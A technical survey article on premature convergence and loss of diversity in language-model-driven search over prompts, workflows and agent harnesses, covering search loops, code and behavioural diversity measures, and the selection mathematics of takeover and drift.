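# Loss of diversity in automated search over prompts, workflows and agent designs

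## What automated design search is and what it means to lose diversity

Automated design search uses a language model to write and improve the prompts, workflows or programs through which language models do practical work. People supply a set of tasks and a way of scoring the results. A program then asks a language model for a new design, runs that design on the tasks, stores the score and asks again, often for dozens of rounds. This replaces a good deal of trial and error by engineers. But often, after a few rounds, nearly every new design is a variant of one idea, and the rest of the search goes into refining it.

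### Agents, harnesses and base models

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, and it can request a command but cannot run one. Using it to repair a faulty program therefore requires software that gives it the bug report, runs the commands it requests, returns their output and ends the job at the right time. This software, together with its instructions and tool descriptions, is called the harness. The model is called the base model, and the two together make an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common shorthand, "Agent = Model + Harness".

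Older papers use "scaffold" where newer ones use "harness", and some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The broad sense, in which the harness is everything except the base model, suits design search best because a search may change any of it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness in this sense. It runs the loop and decides when to stop, offers tools, assembles the text for each model call, stores memories, shortens the text when it grows too long, and hands work to sub-agents. It also enforces permissions and keeps the logs. Some of an agent's safety checks are therefore in code that a search may be free to rewrite.

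Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. Design search holds the base model's weights fixed, so a change in score comes from the design or from luck, since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

### The search loop

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides automated design search into three parts: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is the set of possible designs, which may be prompts, workflows or whole programs. The search algorithm determines which designs to try next. The evaluation function scores each design, usually by how many tasks it solves, though it could also include cost, speed or safety.

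A very plain version of the loop appears in Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*. It goes like this.

1. Start with a few designs. GRAFT begins with five agent programs that people wrote by hand, and scores each on a fixed set of validation tasks.
2. Choose what to show the proposer, the language model that writes new designs (some papers say "meta-agent" or "mutation operator"). GRAFT draws a handful of designs at random, takes the best of the handful as one parent, and picks a second parent the same way. The proposer receives the code and score of both, with samples of their successful and failed runs.
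3. Write a new design. The proposer combines parts of the two parents and adds something that neither had.
4. Test it on the same tasks as its parents.
5. Store it, or drop it. GRAFT puts old and new designs together and keeps the five with the highest scores.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The fifth step has a compact form. If P(t) is the population in round t, Q(t) the new designs that ran properly, and N the size limit, then

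P(t+1) = Top_N( P(t) ∪ Q(t) ).

The population is the set of designs from which the search currently picks parents. If a search keeps only the five best designs, it discards any design that falls to sixth place, however unusual that design is. Other searches also keep an archive of earlier designs that can still serve as parents whether or not they are among the best.

### From prompts to whole harnesses

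The same loop can change small parts of a system or large ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) varies only the wording of prompts and leaves the order of the model calls alone. It runs one candidate on a small batch of tasks, has a language model rewrite the prompt using the logs, scores and error messages, and adds the new prompt to its pool if the score on that batch goes up. It draws parents from the candidates that hold the top score on at least one task, so a prompt that does well on only a few tasks can still be selected.

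*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches over workflows. A workflow is a series of model calls plus the code that sets their order, branches and repetitions. The search builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. Each round, it picks a node, has a language model edit that workflow, tests the result and records whether the edit helped. It can also pick a blank template as the parent in any round, so it can always start again from scratch.

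In Meta Agent Search, an algorithm by Hu and colleagues, the proposer writes the agent itself as a Python function. The search starts from an archive of known designs, including one that has the model reason step by step before it answers. In each round, the proposer describes a new idea, codes it, reviews it twice for novelty and repairs it if it crashes. The agent then joins the archive with its score. Because the archive only grows, a design that did badly in round five can still supply a part in round twenty. The field calls such a design a stepping stone.

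People wanted programs that improve themselves long before language models existed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its own problem-solving rules as editable objects and tried out changes to them. It relied heavily on its user to judge the output and discard unproductive changes. Language models made plausible changes easy to generate, and automatic scoring replaced much of the user's work. Early systems based on language models, such as PromptBreeder, changed only the text of prompts. The 2024 work on workflows and agent programs extended the search to code, while prompt search continued. In related systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code.

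In 2026 attention moved to the whole harness, in work now usually called harness evolution. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, replaced the single call to a proposer with a coding agent that browses a folder holding the code, scores and run logs of every earlier harness. They think this became practical only around the start of that year, when coding agents improved sharply. By their count, earlier text optimisers worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens of context per step (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a single evaluation in their setting can produce up to ten million. Meta-Harness has no rule for picking parents, because the proposer chooses which files to open. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, include two more systems in this line of work: Agentic Harness Engineering, which revises prompts,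 tools, skills and long-term memory together, and AEVO, which edits the procedure that steers the later search.

### Convergence, and when it comes too soon

Lee and colleagues write the aim of the search in one line. For a fixed base model, let a harness H produce a run τ on a task x, and let r(τ, x) be the reward for that run. The search looks for

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ],

the harness with the highest expected reward over the tasks. Nothing in the expression rewards variety. Diversity has value here only as a means, if it helps the search reach a better H or leaves people with alternatives worth having.

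That is why convergence, the growing similarity of the designs in a population, is not a fault in itself. A search is meant to find a good idea and then refine its details. Suppose the best harness for some set of programming tasks runs the tests before it submits an answer. A search that discovers this should carry the step into its later designs. If the population stayed as mixed as it was at the start, the search would have learned nothing.

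The harmful form of diversity loss is premature convergence, a term from research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) defines it as the collapse of the population into copies of one solution, or very similar ones, before the search has properly explored the space. The population is then no longer useful, and the algorithm may behave like a simple local search, which tries small changes to one solution, but with the added overhead of maintaining many near-duplicates. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) uses "gene convergence" for the loss of diversity and "premature convergence" for settling on an inferior solution, so observing the first does not establish the second.

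Showing that a search narrowed too early requires evidence about designs it did not find. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, turn this into a test with three conditions. The search must have narrowed to a few underlying ideas, its best score must have stopped or nearly stopped rising with much of the budget unspent, and its best result must fall well short of a reference solution that somebody has reached. Without that gap, they do not call it collapse, because the search may have arrived at a competitive answer.

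It is hard to find a reference for judging a search over agent designs. A computer can check every solution to a small enough puzzle, but nobody can list every possible harness, so the search's result has to be compared with that of another search, a longer run or a good human design. None of these is sure to be the best attainable. If the reference performs better, the search missed something, but finding no such gap is only weak evidence that it missed nothing.

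Whether a search has lost diversity also depends on which candidates count as alike. Ran and colleagues distinguish candidates from principles, the design ideas that families of candidates share. One of their examples concerns kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel can follow one principle and pad its data into one big matrix multiplication, or follow another and split the data into blocks, then merge the partial results. Kernels that differ only in block size are candidates under the same principle. A search can keep producing dozens of them, each with different code, long after it has stopped exploring other principles.

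Researchers in evolutionary computation have long made a related distinction. Sudholt gives the example of the strings 0011 and 1100, which differ in every position but are effectively the same solution if the score depends only on the number of ones. For agents, the corresponding terms are structural diversity, meaning differences in the designs' text or code, and behavioural diversity, meaning differences in what the designs do, such as which tasks they solve. Two agents with different code may fail on exactly the same tasks.

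### Two problems that look similar

If a language model is asked the same open question fifty times, many of its answers will resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) distinguishes this repetition within one model from sameness across different models. Both occur in responses to a given prompt, without the rounds, scores or parents involved in a search. A search narrows over time, under feedback from its own results. But the proposer in a search is a language model with the same tendencies, so the search may begin with less variety than its number of designs suggests.

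Sameness is also harder to measure than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that answers to the same prompt are similar partly because they address the same prompt, and that a fair comparison should use answers that express different ideas about the same thing. Some excess similarity remains under this stricter comparison, and the paper leaves the larger question open. The objection also applies to design search. Every harness for repairing software has to read files and run commands, so that similarity isn't evidence that the search has narrowed.

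The other related problem is overfitting, in which a design improves on the tasks that guided the search but not on new ones. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work on harness evolution for taking the feedback and the final score from the same benchmark, which leaves readers unable to tell a better harness from one that fits those particular tasks. Lee and colleagues describe a "search set" kept separate from the final test, but their coding experiment used the same tasks for search and evaluation, as Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransHarness*.

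Overfitting and loss of diversity can occur separately. A search that collects twenty different tricks, each exploiting a quirk of the benchmark, has overfitted but is still diverse. If it instead settles on one idea that works on every task, it has lost diversity without overfitting. The two problems need different remedies, because testing on new tasks reveals overfitting but doesn't recover designs that the search dropped early on.

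### Where variety goes, and why it matters for safety

A search can lose variety at several steps of the loop, and the most familiar is selection. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a search which always builds on its current best design often ends in a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. How quickly this happens depends on the selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favours high scores when it picks parents or survivors.

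The proposal step can narrow the search even when selection is mild. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes a recurring observation that language models seem to push programs towards particular structures when they alter them. Builders of such systems have mostly treated this as a nuisance and tried to correct it with archives or with filters that reject near-copies. One of the first systems to use a language model in this way already included a quality-diversity algorithm. Algorithms of this kind, such as MAP-Elites, look for many good designs that differ in chosen respects.

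Diversity can also be lost through the memory of past attempts. The proposer usually sees some record of what the search has tried, and *PACEvolve* (2026) describes how this record fills with failures during a run while the suggestions become more and more local. Fixing the loss of diversity at one step may not help at another. For example, an archive of fifty varied designs may make no difference if the proposer only reads about the top three, or turns whatever it reads into the same kind of program.

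Most of the research treats loss of diversity as a matter of performance, because a narrow search might miss a higher-scoring design. Losing diversity also raises two questions about safety. The first is whether a narrow search misses safer designs. Hu and colleagues allow for safety in the evaluation function, but their own algorithm maximises performance, and nothing in such a search favours keeping an agent that asks permission more often and solves slightly fewer tasks. Sudholt lists giving a decision maker several options among the benefits of a diverse population, but a decision maker can't choose a cautious design that the search has already discarded.

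The other question is what happens after the search, when a winning design is used in many places. Widespread reliance on one model, harness or design is usually called monoculture. Agents that share a harness or base model may share its weaknesses, so an input that makes one fail may make the others fail at the same time. Separate evidence is needed to show whether convergence during the search adds to the risk that a shared base model already creates.

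## How diversity among agent designs is measured

A diversity measure assigns a number to a set of designs. Computing it requires choosing what to compare (the designs' text, their code structure or their results) and how to combine the comparisons. Depending on these choices, the same set can look varied or nearly uniform. Comparing text takes little compute because the designs don't have to run. Comparing results requires test results for every task, but a search already collects many of these when it scores its designs.

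### Distance between programs

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) scales it by the size of the larger program, so that long programs do not look different merely because they are long:

d(a, b) = edits(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

Renaming a variable that occurs fifty times costs at least fifty edits and changes nothing about what the program does. Syntax-tree distance removes some of this noise. A parser turns the program into a tree whose nodes are loops, conditions, function calls and so on, and spacing and comments drop out. Let Δ be the lowest cost of inserting, deleting and renaming nodes until one tree becomes the other, and |T| the number of nodes in a tree. *OpenClassGen* (2025) then gives the similarity as

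TSED = 1 − Δ(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|).

A variant that needs less computation cuts both trees into small pieces and computes the Jaccard distance, 1 − |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|, where S₁ and S₂ are the collections of pieces from the two trees.

None of these distances depends on running the program, so they can rate two programs as similar when they behave differently, or as different when they behave the same. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. Swapping one comparison operator leaves the code 99% similar to the original but makes every answer wrong. A one-line version that reverses the word is only 48% similar, yet it always gives the same answer as the original.

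Some working systems use even cruder measures. The search system OpenEvolve compares programs by their length, number of line breaks and set of characters. *CURIO* (2026) points out that adding a comment can change this score, while two quite different programs can have a distance of zero. *Mutation Without Variation* instead counts distinct program skeletons, because a chain of edits can keep producing new text while visiting only one or two skeletons in 300 steps.

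### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training places related texts close together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a system for evolving programs, filters new programs by their similarity to existing ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful.

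The measured diversity of a population depends partly on which embedding model the researcher picks. Researchers want embeddings that capture what code does and ignore how it is written. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, tested 14 embedding models and found that those that kept more information about style and structure tended to be worse at grouping programs by function.

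Embedding distance can make a program look new when only its names or comments have changed, if enough of the text changes. In *CreativeBench* (2026), different models' solutions to the same task were an average cosine distance of 0.0813 apart. Renaming one variable moved a program by 0.0008, about 1% of that average, but lengthening its comments from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.0333, about 41%. *CLARC* (2026) likewise found that embeddings move further as more tokens change, even when the logic stays the same. This is a problem for measuring diversity among harnesses, because much of a harness is prompt text that a proposer can reword at length without changing what the agent does.

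### Which tasks each design solves

Behavioural measures start from results. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, represent each agent by an evaluation vector with one entry per task, in the simplest case 1 if the agent solved it and 0 if it did not. If S_A is the set of tasks that agent A solves, the cosine similarity of two such vectors becomes

cos(A, B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / √(|S_A| · |S_B|).

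Coverage is the share of the n tasks that at least one agent in the set solves, |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ …| / n.

Suppose agents A and B have completely different code, but both solve tasks 1 to 7 out of 10. Agent C solves tasks 1 to 4 and 8 to 10. All three score 70%. A code measure would rate A and B as a diverse pair, but they have a similarity of 7/7 = 1 and a coverage of 7/10, so having both gains nothing on these tasks. A and C share four of their seven successes, so they have a similarity of 4/7 and a coverage of 10/10.

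Cosine similarity can make a population seem to lose diversity simply because the search improves its agents. Two agents that each solve seven of ten tasks must have at least four successes in common, so their similarity is at least 4/7. If each solves nine, it is at least 8/9. Strong agents therefore look alike even when they never fail on the same task. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias. As a check, they used Hamming distance, the share of tasks on which two results differ, and saw similar trends. But accuracy limits that measure too, since two agents at 90% accuracy can differ on at most a fifth of the tasks.

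A better correction compares shared failures with what chance would produce. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, do this for pairs of programs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independent failures would coincide on E = F₁F₂/T tests on average. With O as the observed number of shared failures, the score is

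Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

A score of zero means the failures coincide as often as chance predicts, and a positive score means they coincide more often. The table adds agent D, which fails only task 1, and agent E, which fails only task 2.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Hamming distance | Coverage | Shared-failure score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 7/10 | +3.0 |
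| A and C | 0.57 | 0.6 | 10/10 | −1.3 |
| D and E | 0.89 | 0.2 | 10/10 | −0.3 |

D and E score close to zero because one failure each is hardly any evidence, and this is less misleading than calling them "89% similar". The formula assumes that all tests are equally likely to fail, so one very hard task that every agent fails raises the score of every pair, whatever their designs. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing edge cases separately.

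Chance variation between runs can also make one design look like two. If an agent solves any task with probability 0.7, independently on each attempt, two of its runs would both succeed on about 49% of the tasks. The cosine similarity between their results would be roughly 0.7, so they might be mistaken for runs of different designs. Real agents are more consistent than this, but researchers have to run the same design again to measure how much more.

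Luck inflates coverage more than it inflates the other measures, because a question counts as covered if just one agent guesses it correctly, and adding an agent can never lower the total. Ten agents guessing at random on a four-option test will cover about 94% of the questions. El and colleagues report coverage of 89% to 99% for pools of 90 agents. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, their pools covered more than 90%, although the best single designs solved about a third. Some of that may be real complementarity, but coverage alone cannot distinguish it from guessing. Turning coverage into performance also requires knowing which agent to trust on each question.

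### The effective number of designs

Averaging pairwise distances is the obvious way to combine them, but the average barely responds to added diversity when a population is already diverse. If a population consists of m equally large groups, with a distance of 0 between designs in the same group and 1 between designs in different groups, the mean distance over all pairs (including each design paired with itself) is 1 − 1/m. Going from 50 groups to 100 raises the mean only from 0.98 to 0.99.

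Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, take their alternative from ecology, where researchers speak of the effective number of species: a forest of ten species in which one accounts for nearly every tree is hardly more diverse than a forest of one. To compute the Vendi score of n items, put their pairwise similarities into an n × n matrix K, with 1 on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n. Then

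VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

The score is 1 if all items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. It doubles when the 50 groups become 100.

With the cosine similarities from the example, the pair A and B scores 1. The eigenvalues for A and C are 11/14 and 3/14, which give a score of about 1.68. Adding B to that pair leaves coverage at 10/10 but lowers the score to about 1.61, because two of the three agents now behave identically. A and B would score 2 under a code measure that put their similarity at zero.

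The Vendi score has all the faults of the similarity measure it is computed from, as *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) notes for embeddings. A Vendi score and a mean distance computed from the same embeddings therefore do not confirm each other, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes of its own results. Sample size also affects the score. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared equal amounts of text from the early and late parts of long model conversations, and the normalised score fell only from 0.716 to 0.696. Variants of the score differ in sensitivity, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low-order versions for detecting rare items and the infinite-order version for detecting duplicates.

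Diversity measures can also steer a search while it runs. *VendiEvolve* tracks how spread out the population is to detect collapse, and keeps semantically distinct programs in the proposer's input. It improved the final result on circle packing, a geometry problem with an exact score, and preserved useful intermediate structures in 3D object design.

### When code and behaviour disagree

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) checked how well such measures work on whole harnesses. Their search evolves coding agents for functionality and security. In an offline analysis that did not affect the search, they pooled 137 harness variants from 34 sets of runs on BaxBench, a benchmark of secure web programming. They computed Jaccard distances over sequences of five tokens, chains of three syntax-tree nodes, and source lines, and combined them with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

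The pool contained some widely separated families of variants, each full of near-copies. The average distance between two variants was therefore high, at 0.345, while the average distance from a variant to its nearest neighbour was 0.014, about 25 times smaller. The pool also included intermediate edits that the search never tested, which lowers the nearest-neighbour average. The number of distinct designs depended heavily on the threshold for counting variants as the same, falling from 112 at a distance of 0.001 to 9 at 0.05. Syntax-tree distance averaged 0.162, against 0.417 for tokens and 0.433 for lines, so a good deal of the apparent variety was rewording.

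Only 31 of the variants had scores. Yu and colleagues took the 465 pairs these form and correlated code distance with objective distance, the gap between two harnesses' security and functionality scores, which each run from 0 to 1. The correlation was +0.030, essentially zero. Some pairs with nearly identical code had objective distances as large as 0.9.

This is strong evidence against using code distance as a stand-in for differences in score. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in general, because objective distance compares overall scores rather than results on individual tasks. In the example, A, B and C would all be at distance zero from one another, although C solves three tasks that A fails. The 31 scored variants are also a biased subset, and without confidence intervals it is hard to know how much of the scatter is noise in the scores.

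*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a richer measure of behaviour and also found a gap between diversity of behaviour and diversity of code. In the experiment, a language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round evolved a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. There were 96 independent runs with different starting programs. Each champion's behaviour was measured by its results against each of 317 programs written by people, and its code was represented by a text embedding.

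Over the rounds, the champions of different runs became more alike in behaviour, while the variance of their code embeddings stayed about the same. Measuring only the code would have missed this convergence. The effect was weak and appeared only in statistics across many runs. It also concerns similarity between separate searches rather than loss of variety within one population.

The code embeddings did contain some information about behaviour. A simple linear model trained on them predicted what share of the human-written opponents a program would beat or tie with, and accounted for a little under half of the variance. A trained predictor probably captures behaviour better than a plain distance because it can pick out the few features of the code that matter, whereas the distance also counts those that do not.

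Some differences in harnesses don't appear in the code. Yu and colleagues' harnesses plan a workflow for each task as they run, and one of them planned seven differently shaped workflows over 28 tasks, but every code measure counts it as a single design. Detecting this kind of variety requires logs of what the agent did. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes recording the sequence of steps in each run, such as search, read, answer, and computing the entropy of the distribution of sequences, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of runs that follow a given sequence. High entropy may mean that the agent has a broad repertoire or only that it behaves erratically.

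### What a good report of diversity would contain

The full table of results, with a row for each design and a column for each task, is the most useful thing a researcher could publish, because anyone can use it to compute similarity, coverage and shared failures. It should come with a few repeated runs of the same design, because differences between designs are not evidence of diversity if they are smaller than the differences between those runs. The report should also state which designs it includes, and whether rejected and untested ones count.

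Results should be reported with at least one measure of structural diversity, preferably based on syntax trees, and the number of distinct designs at several thresholds. Comparisons between searches, or between early and late rounds, require sets of equal size. *SpecEvo* (2026), for example, compares its code-diversity index only between archives of similar size. Average and best scores should appear next to every diversity figure, because a population of broken agents can be extremely varied. It also helps to have a person or a language model read some of the designs, since metrics can show that two harnesses differ without showing that the difference matters. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) combines model judges, embeddings and word-level features on the grounds that each is unreliable alone.

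Yu and colleagues suggest logging the number of distinct designs and the nearest-neighbour distance after every round, so a collapse in diversity is visible when it happens. They advise against using their combined diversity index as a target, because an operator that rewrites text at random would raise it.

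## How selection shrinks a population of designs

Repeatedly selecting the best designs reduces variety even when the proposer is unbiased. The population has a fixed size, so each extra descendant of a high-scoring design takes the place of a descendant of another design. The rate of loss is easiest to calculate for a simplified search that copies designs without changing them. A set of copies in this simplified search can represent a family of designs in a real search that differ in detail but descend from the same early idea.

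### How one design takes over

Searches that use language models usually give high-scoring designs a better chance of becoming parents (*EvoMaestro*, 2026). One common method is a tournament, in which the search draws s designs at random and picks the one with the highest score, as GRAFT does. In the simplified search, each generation consists of N tournaments, which fill a new population of N designs.

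Let p(t) be the share of the population that consists of copies of the best design. A copy wins the tournament unless all s draws miss it. One draw misses with probability 1 − p(t), and s independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p(t))^s. The expected share in the next generation is therefore

p(t+1) = 1 − (1 − p(t))^s.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, solve this by following the rest of the population, q = 1 − p. Since q(t+1) = q(t)^s, it follows that q(t) = q(0)^(s^t). The best design starts with one copy, so q(0) = 1 − 1/N, and they count the takeover as complete when q has fallen to 1/N. For large N this gives s^t ≈ N ln N, or

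t* ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of iterations until the whole population consists of copies of the best member, starting from a single copy.

With 100 designs and tournaments of two, the best design's share grows from 1% to about 2%, 4% and 8% in the first three generations. It reaches 47% in the sixth and 99% in the ninth, close to the formula's takeover time of 8.8 generations. Miller and Goldberg describe in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* how selection pressure rises with the number of competitors in each tournament. Tournaments of five would finish the takeover in fewer than four generations. A larger population offers little protection because N enters the formula only through its logarithm. Doubling the population to 200 delays the takeover by little more than one generation.

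Tournaments work this fast because a design that leads by one point wins as surely as one that leads by thirty. If a design's chance of becoming a parent is instead proportional to its score, selection weakens as scores draw together. For 100 designs with scores spread evenly between zero and the maximum, Goldberg and Deb's formula for proportional selection gives a takeover time of about 460 generations.

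How a search discards designs also adds selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, an algorithm that adds one new design at a time and deletes the worst. Even if Genitor picked parents at random, the best design's share of the population would at first grow by a factor of about 2.7 per generation, compared with 2 for tournaments of two, because every deletion removes some other design. If Genitor also strongly favours high-ranking parents, the factor is about 7.4. An agent search that pools old and new designs and keeps the top five applies the same kind of pressure, however weakly it favours better parents.

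Real searches continue after a takeover because they keep producing new designs. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover time as a rough guide to when a search begins to depend mainly on mutation. From then on, combining two parents adds little because both come from the same family.

### Drift without any selection

A population loses variety even if all its designs are equally good. Suppose each place in the next generation goes to a copy of a randomly chosen design. By chance, some designs get two or three copies and others get none. A family of related designs disappears when none of its members is copied. Biologists call this genetic drift.

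Its average speed follows from a short argument. Pick two members of the new generation. With probability 1/N they are copies of the same parent, so they belong to the same family. Otherwise they have different parents, and are as likely to belong to different families as any two members of the old generation. If D(t) is the probability that two members come from different families, its expected value is

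D(t) = (1 − 1/N)^t · D(0).

In a population of 20, each generation removes 5% of the remaining diversity, and half is gone after about 14 generations. The table compares this with the takeover times from Goldberg and Deb's formula.

| Population size | Takeover, tournaments of two | Takeover, tournaments of five | Half of diversity lost through drift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 generations | 1.3 | 3 |
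| 20 | 6 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 69 |

Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how long drift takes to make a population uniform. They gave all members the same score, switched off mutation and picked each parent independently by roulette-wheel selection. Over 100 runs per setting, this took an average of 205 generations for populations of 100, 394 for populations of 200 and 818 for populations of 400. In each generation, about 37% of the members left no copy.

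Much of this loss is avoidable. Gulayeva and colleagues also tried a method that spins the wheel once and selects the members at N evenly spaced points, which gives each of N equally good members exactly one copy. None of the populations selected this way became uniform within 100,000 generations. The change takes almost no extra work, but it does not slow the takeover by a design that scores higher.

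Drift matters for agent design because testing takes so many agent runs that searches usually keep small populations. Running 20 agents on 100 tasks takes 2,000 runs per generation. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that the classical ways of widening a search, such as producing more offspring or starting from more programs, depend on the budget when a language model writes the candidates. GRAFT, for example, keeps only five designs. Over 30 generations, drift alone would leave a population of 100 with about 74% of its diversity, and a population of five with about 0.1%. The proposer offsets some of this loss by changing the designs it copies, but editing the surviving designs may never bring back an approach that has died out.

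### Deceptive objectives and lucky scores

Takeover does harm mainly because small improvements do not always lead from the current leader to the best design. An objective is deceptive if the steps that raise the score lead away from the best design. Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of its tasks. Adding a step in which it writes its own tests lowers this to 55%, because the agent spends time on the tests and then ignores the results. Making it also read the failures and try again raises the rate to 75%. A search that keeps only its top scorers drops the 55% design before the proposer can make the second change. The search can still reach 75% if one proposal makes both changes, but if each change appears in one proposal out of 20, both appear together in only about one out of 400.

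Theorists study a simple version of this problem with a function called TwoMax, which scores a string of n bits by its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. With 30 bits, the string of all zeros and the string of all ones both score 30, and any route between them that changes one bit at a time passes through a string that scores 15. Theorists use the function to test whether a search can keep both strings of mostly zeros and strings of mostly ones in its population.

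Sudholt reviews proofs for an algorithm that picks parents uniformly at random and replaces its worst member whenever the new string is at least as good. Unless the population is large compared with the string length n, the strings on one of the two hills usually die out before they reach the top. To find that hill's peak, the algorithm then has to flip all n bits in one mutation, which has probability n^(−n).

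*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) found signs that prompt search has a landscape with many peaks. Its system, PromptQuine, deletes tokens from a prompt that contains solved examples, which often leaves near-gibberish that works better than the original. When a greedy search tried deletions in different random orders, it ended at different prompts with clearly different accuracy.

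Wang, Hu and Bing also consider the objective deceptive, partly because accepting small losses had helped in early trials. Their main results offer little support for this. Across six classification tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a greedy search that accepted small losses averaged 74.8%, while a strict greedy search averaged 75.3% and the evolutionary search 77.5%. The two greedy searches also differed in how many deletions they compared at each step, so the effect of accepting losses is unclear.

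Noisy scores can let a design take over the population even if it is no better than the others. If 20 agents each solve 60% of all possible tasks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 20, the best score will average about 80%, purely by luck. With 200 tasks each, it would average about 66%. If the search stores the first score and never repeats the test, the lucky agent keeps its 80% while its equally good descendants score around 60% on new samples, so it keeps winning tournaments for as long as it stays in the population. Testing every agent on the same tasks removes part of this noise, but scores still depend on which tasks were chosen and on random variation between runs.

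Useless parts can also spread. Goldberg and Deb describe how a component with a small effect can become universal because it happened to occur alongside a much better one. For example, if an agent has an excellent retry loop and a pointless instruction, selection for the loop may spread the instruction to every later design. Once the alternatives are gone, mutation has to restore them, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must return together.

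Judging prompts on small samples can make a search less effective. On a task in which GPT-2 rewrites reviews to reverse their sentiment, PromptQuine's evolutionary search reached a combined quality score of 25.8 when it judged prompts on 16 samples and 33.3 when it used 100. A simple greedy search with 200 samples reached 30.2, better than the evolutionary search with 16. Wang, Hu and Bing partly guard against this problem by retesting a shortlist of the best prompts on more data at the end. This can correct the final choice, but it cannot recover the families displaced earlier by prompts that scored well by chance.

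### The classical remedies

The easiest remedy is to weaken selection by using smaller tournaments or choosing parents at random. This lengthens the takeover time, but the algorithm that fails on TwoMax already picks its parents at random. It still fails when exact duplicates are banned, because strings that differ from the first peak by a single bit fill the population and displace those approaching the other peak. A filter that rejects only near-identical agent programs has the same weakness.

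*Fitness sharing* lowers a design's score according to how many similar designs surround it. In the version that Sudholt describes, the shared score is

f′(x) = f(x) / Σ_y sh(x, y), with sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ).

The sum runs over the whole population, including x itself. Here d is a distance, and σ is the distance beyond which designs no longer affect each other. Three identical agents that score 70 would each get about 23, while a very different agent that scores 40 would keep its 40. On TwoMax, sharing finds both peaks efficiently with a population of three or more, given a suitable distance and one new string at a time. With larger batches of offspring, a successful family that produces many children at once lowers its own shared scores and may die out. Agent searches often test new designs in batches, so they could have the same problem.

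Sharing also requires a meaningful measure of distance between designs. For harnesses, Yu and colleagues found that the distance between two programs' code barely predicts the gap in their scores. The effect of sharing also depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, an agent that solves only 25% of its tasks would outrank three good ones just because it is unusual.

*Deterministic crowding* needs no measure of distance between designs. Each new design competes only with its own parent and replaces it if it scores at least as well, so families never compete with each other. On TwoMax, each family is equally likely to reach either peak, and a population of μ members ends up with members on both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ), which is about 94% for five members. However, a family stuck at a low score keeps its place and its share of the test budget indefinitely.

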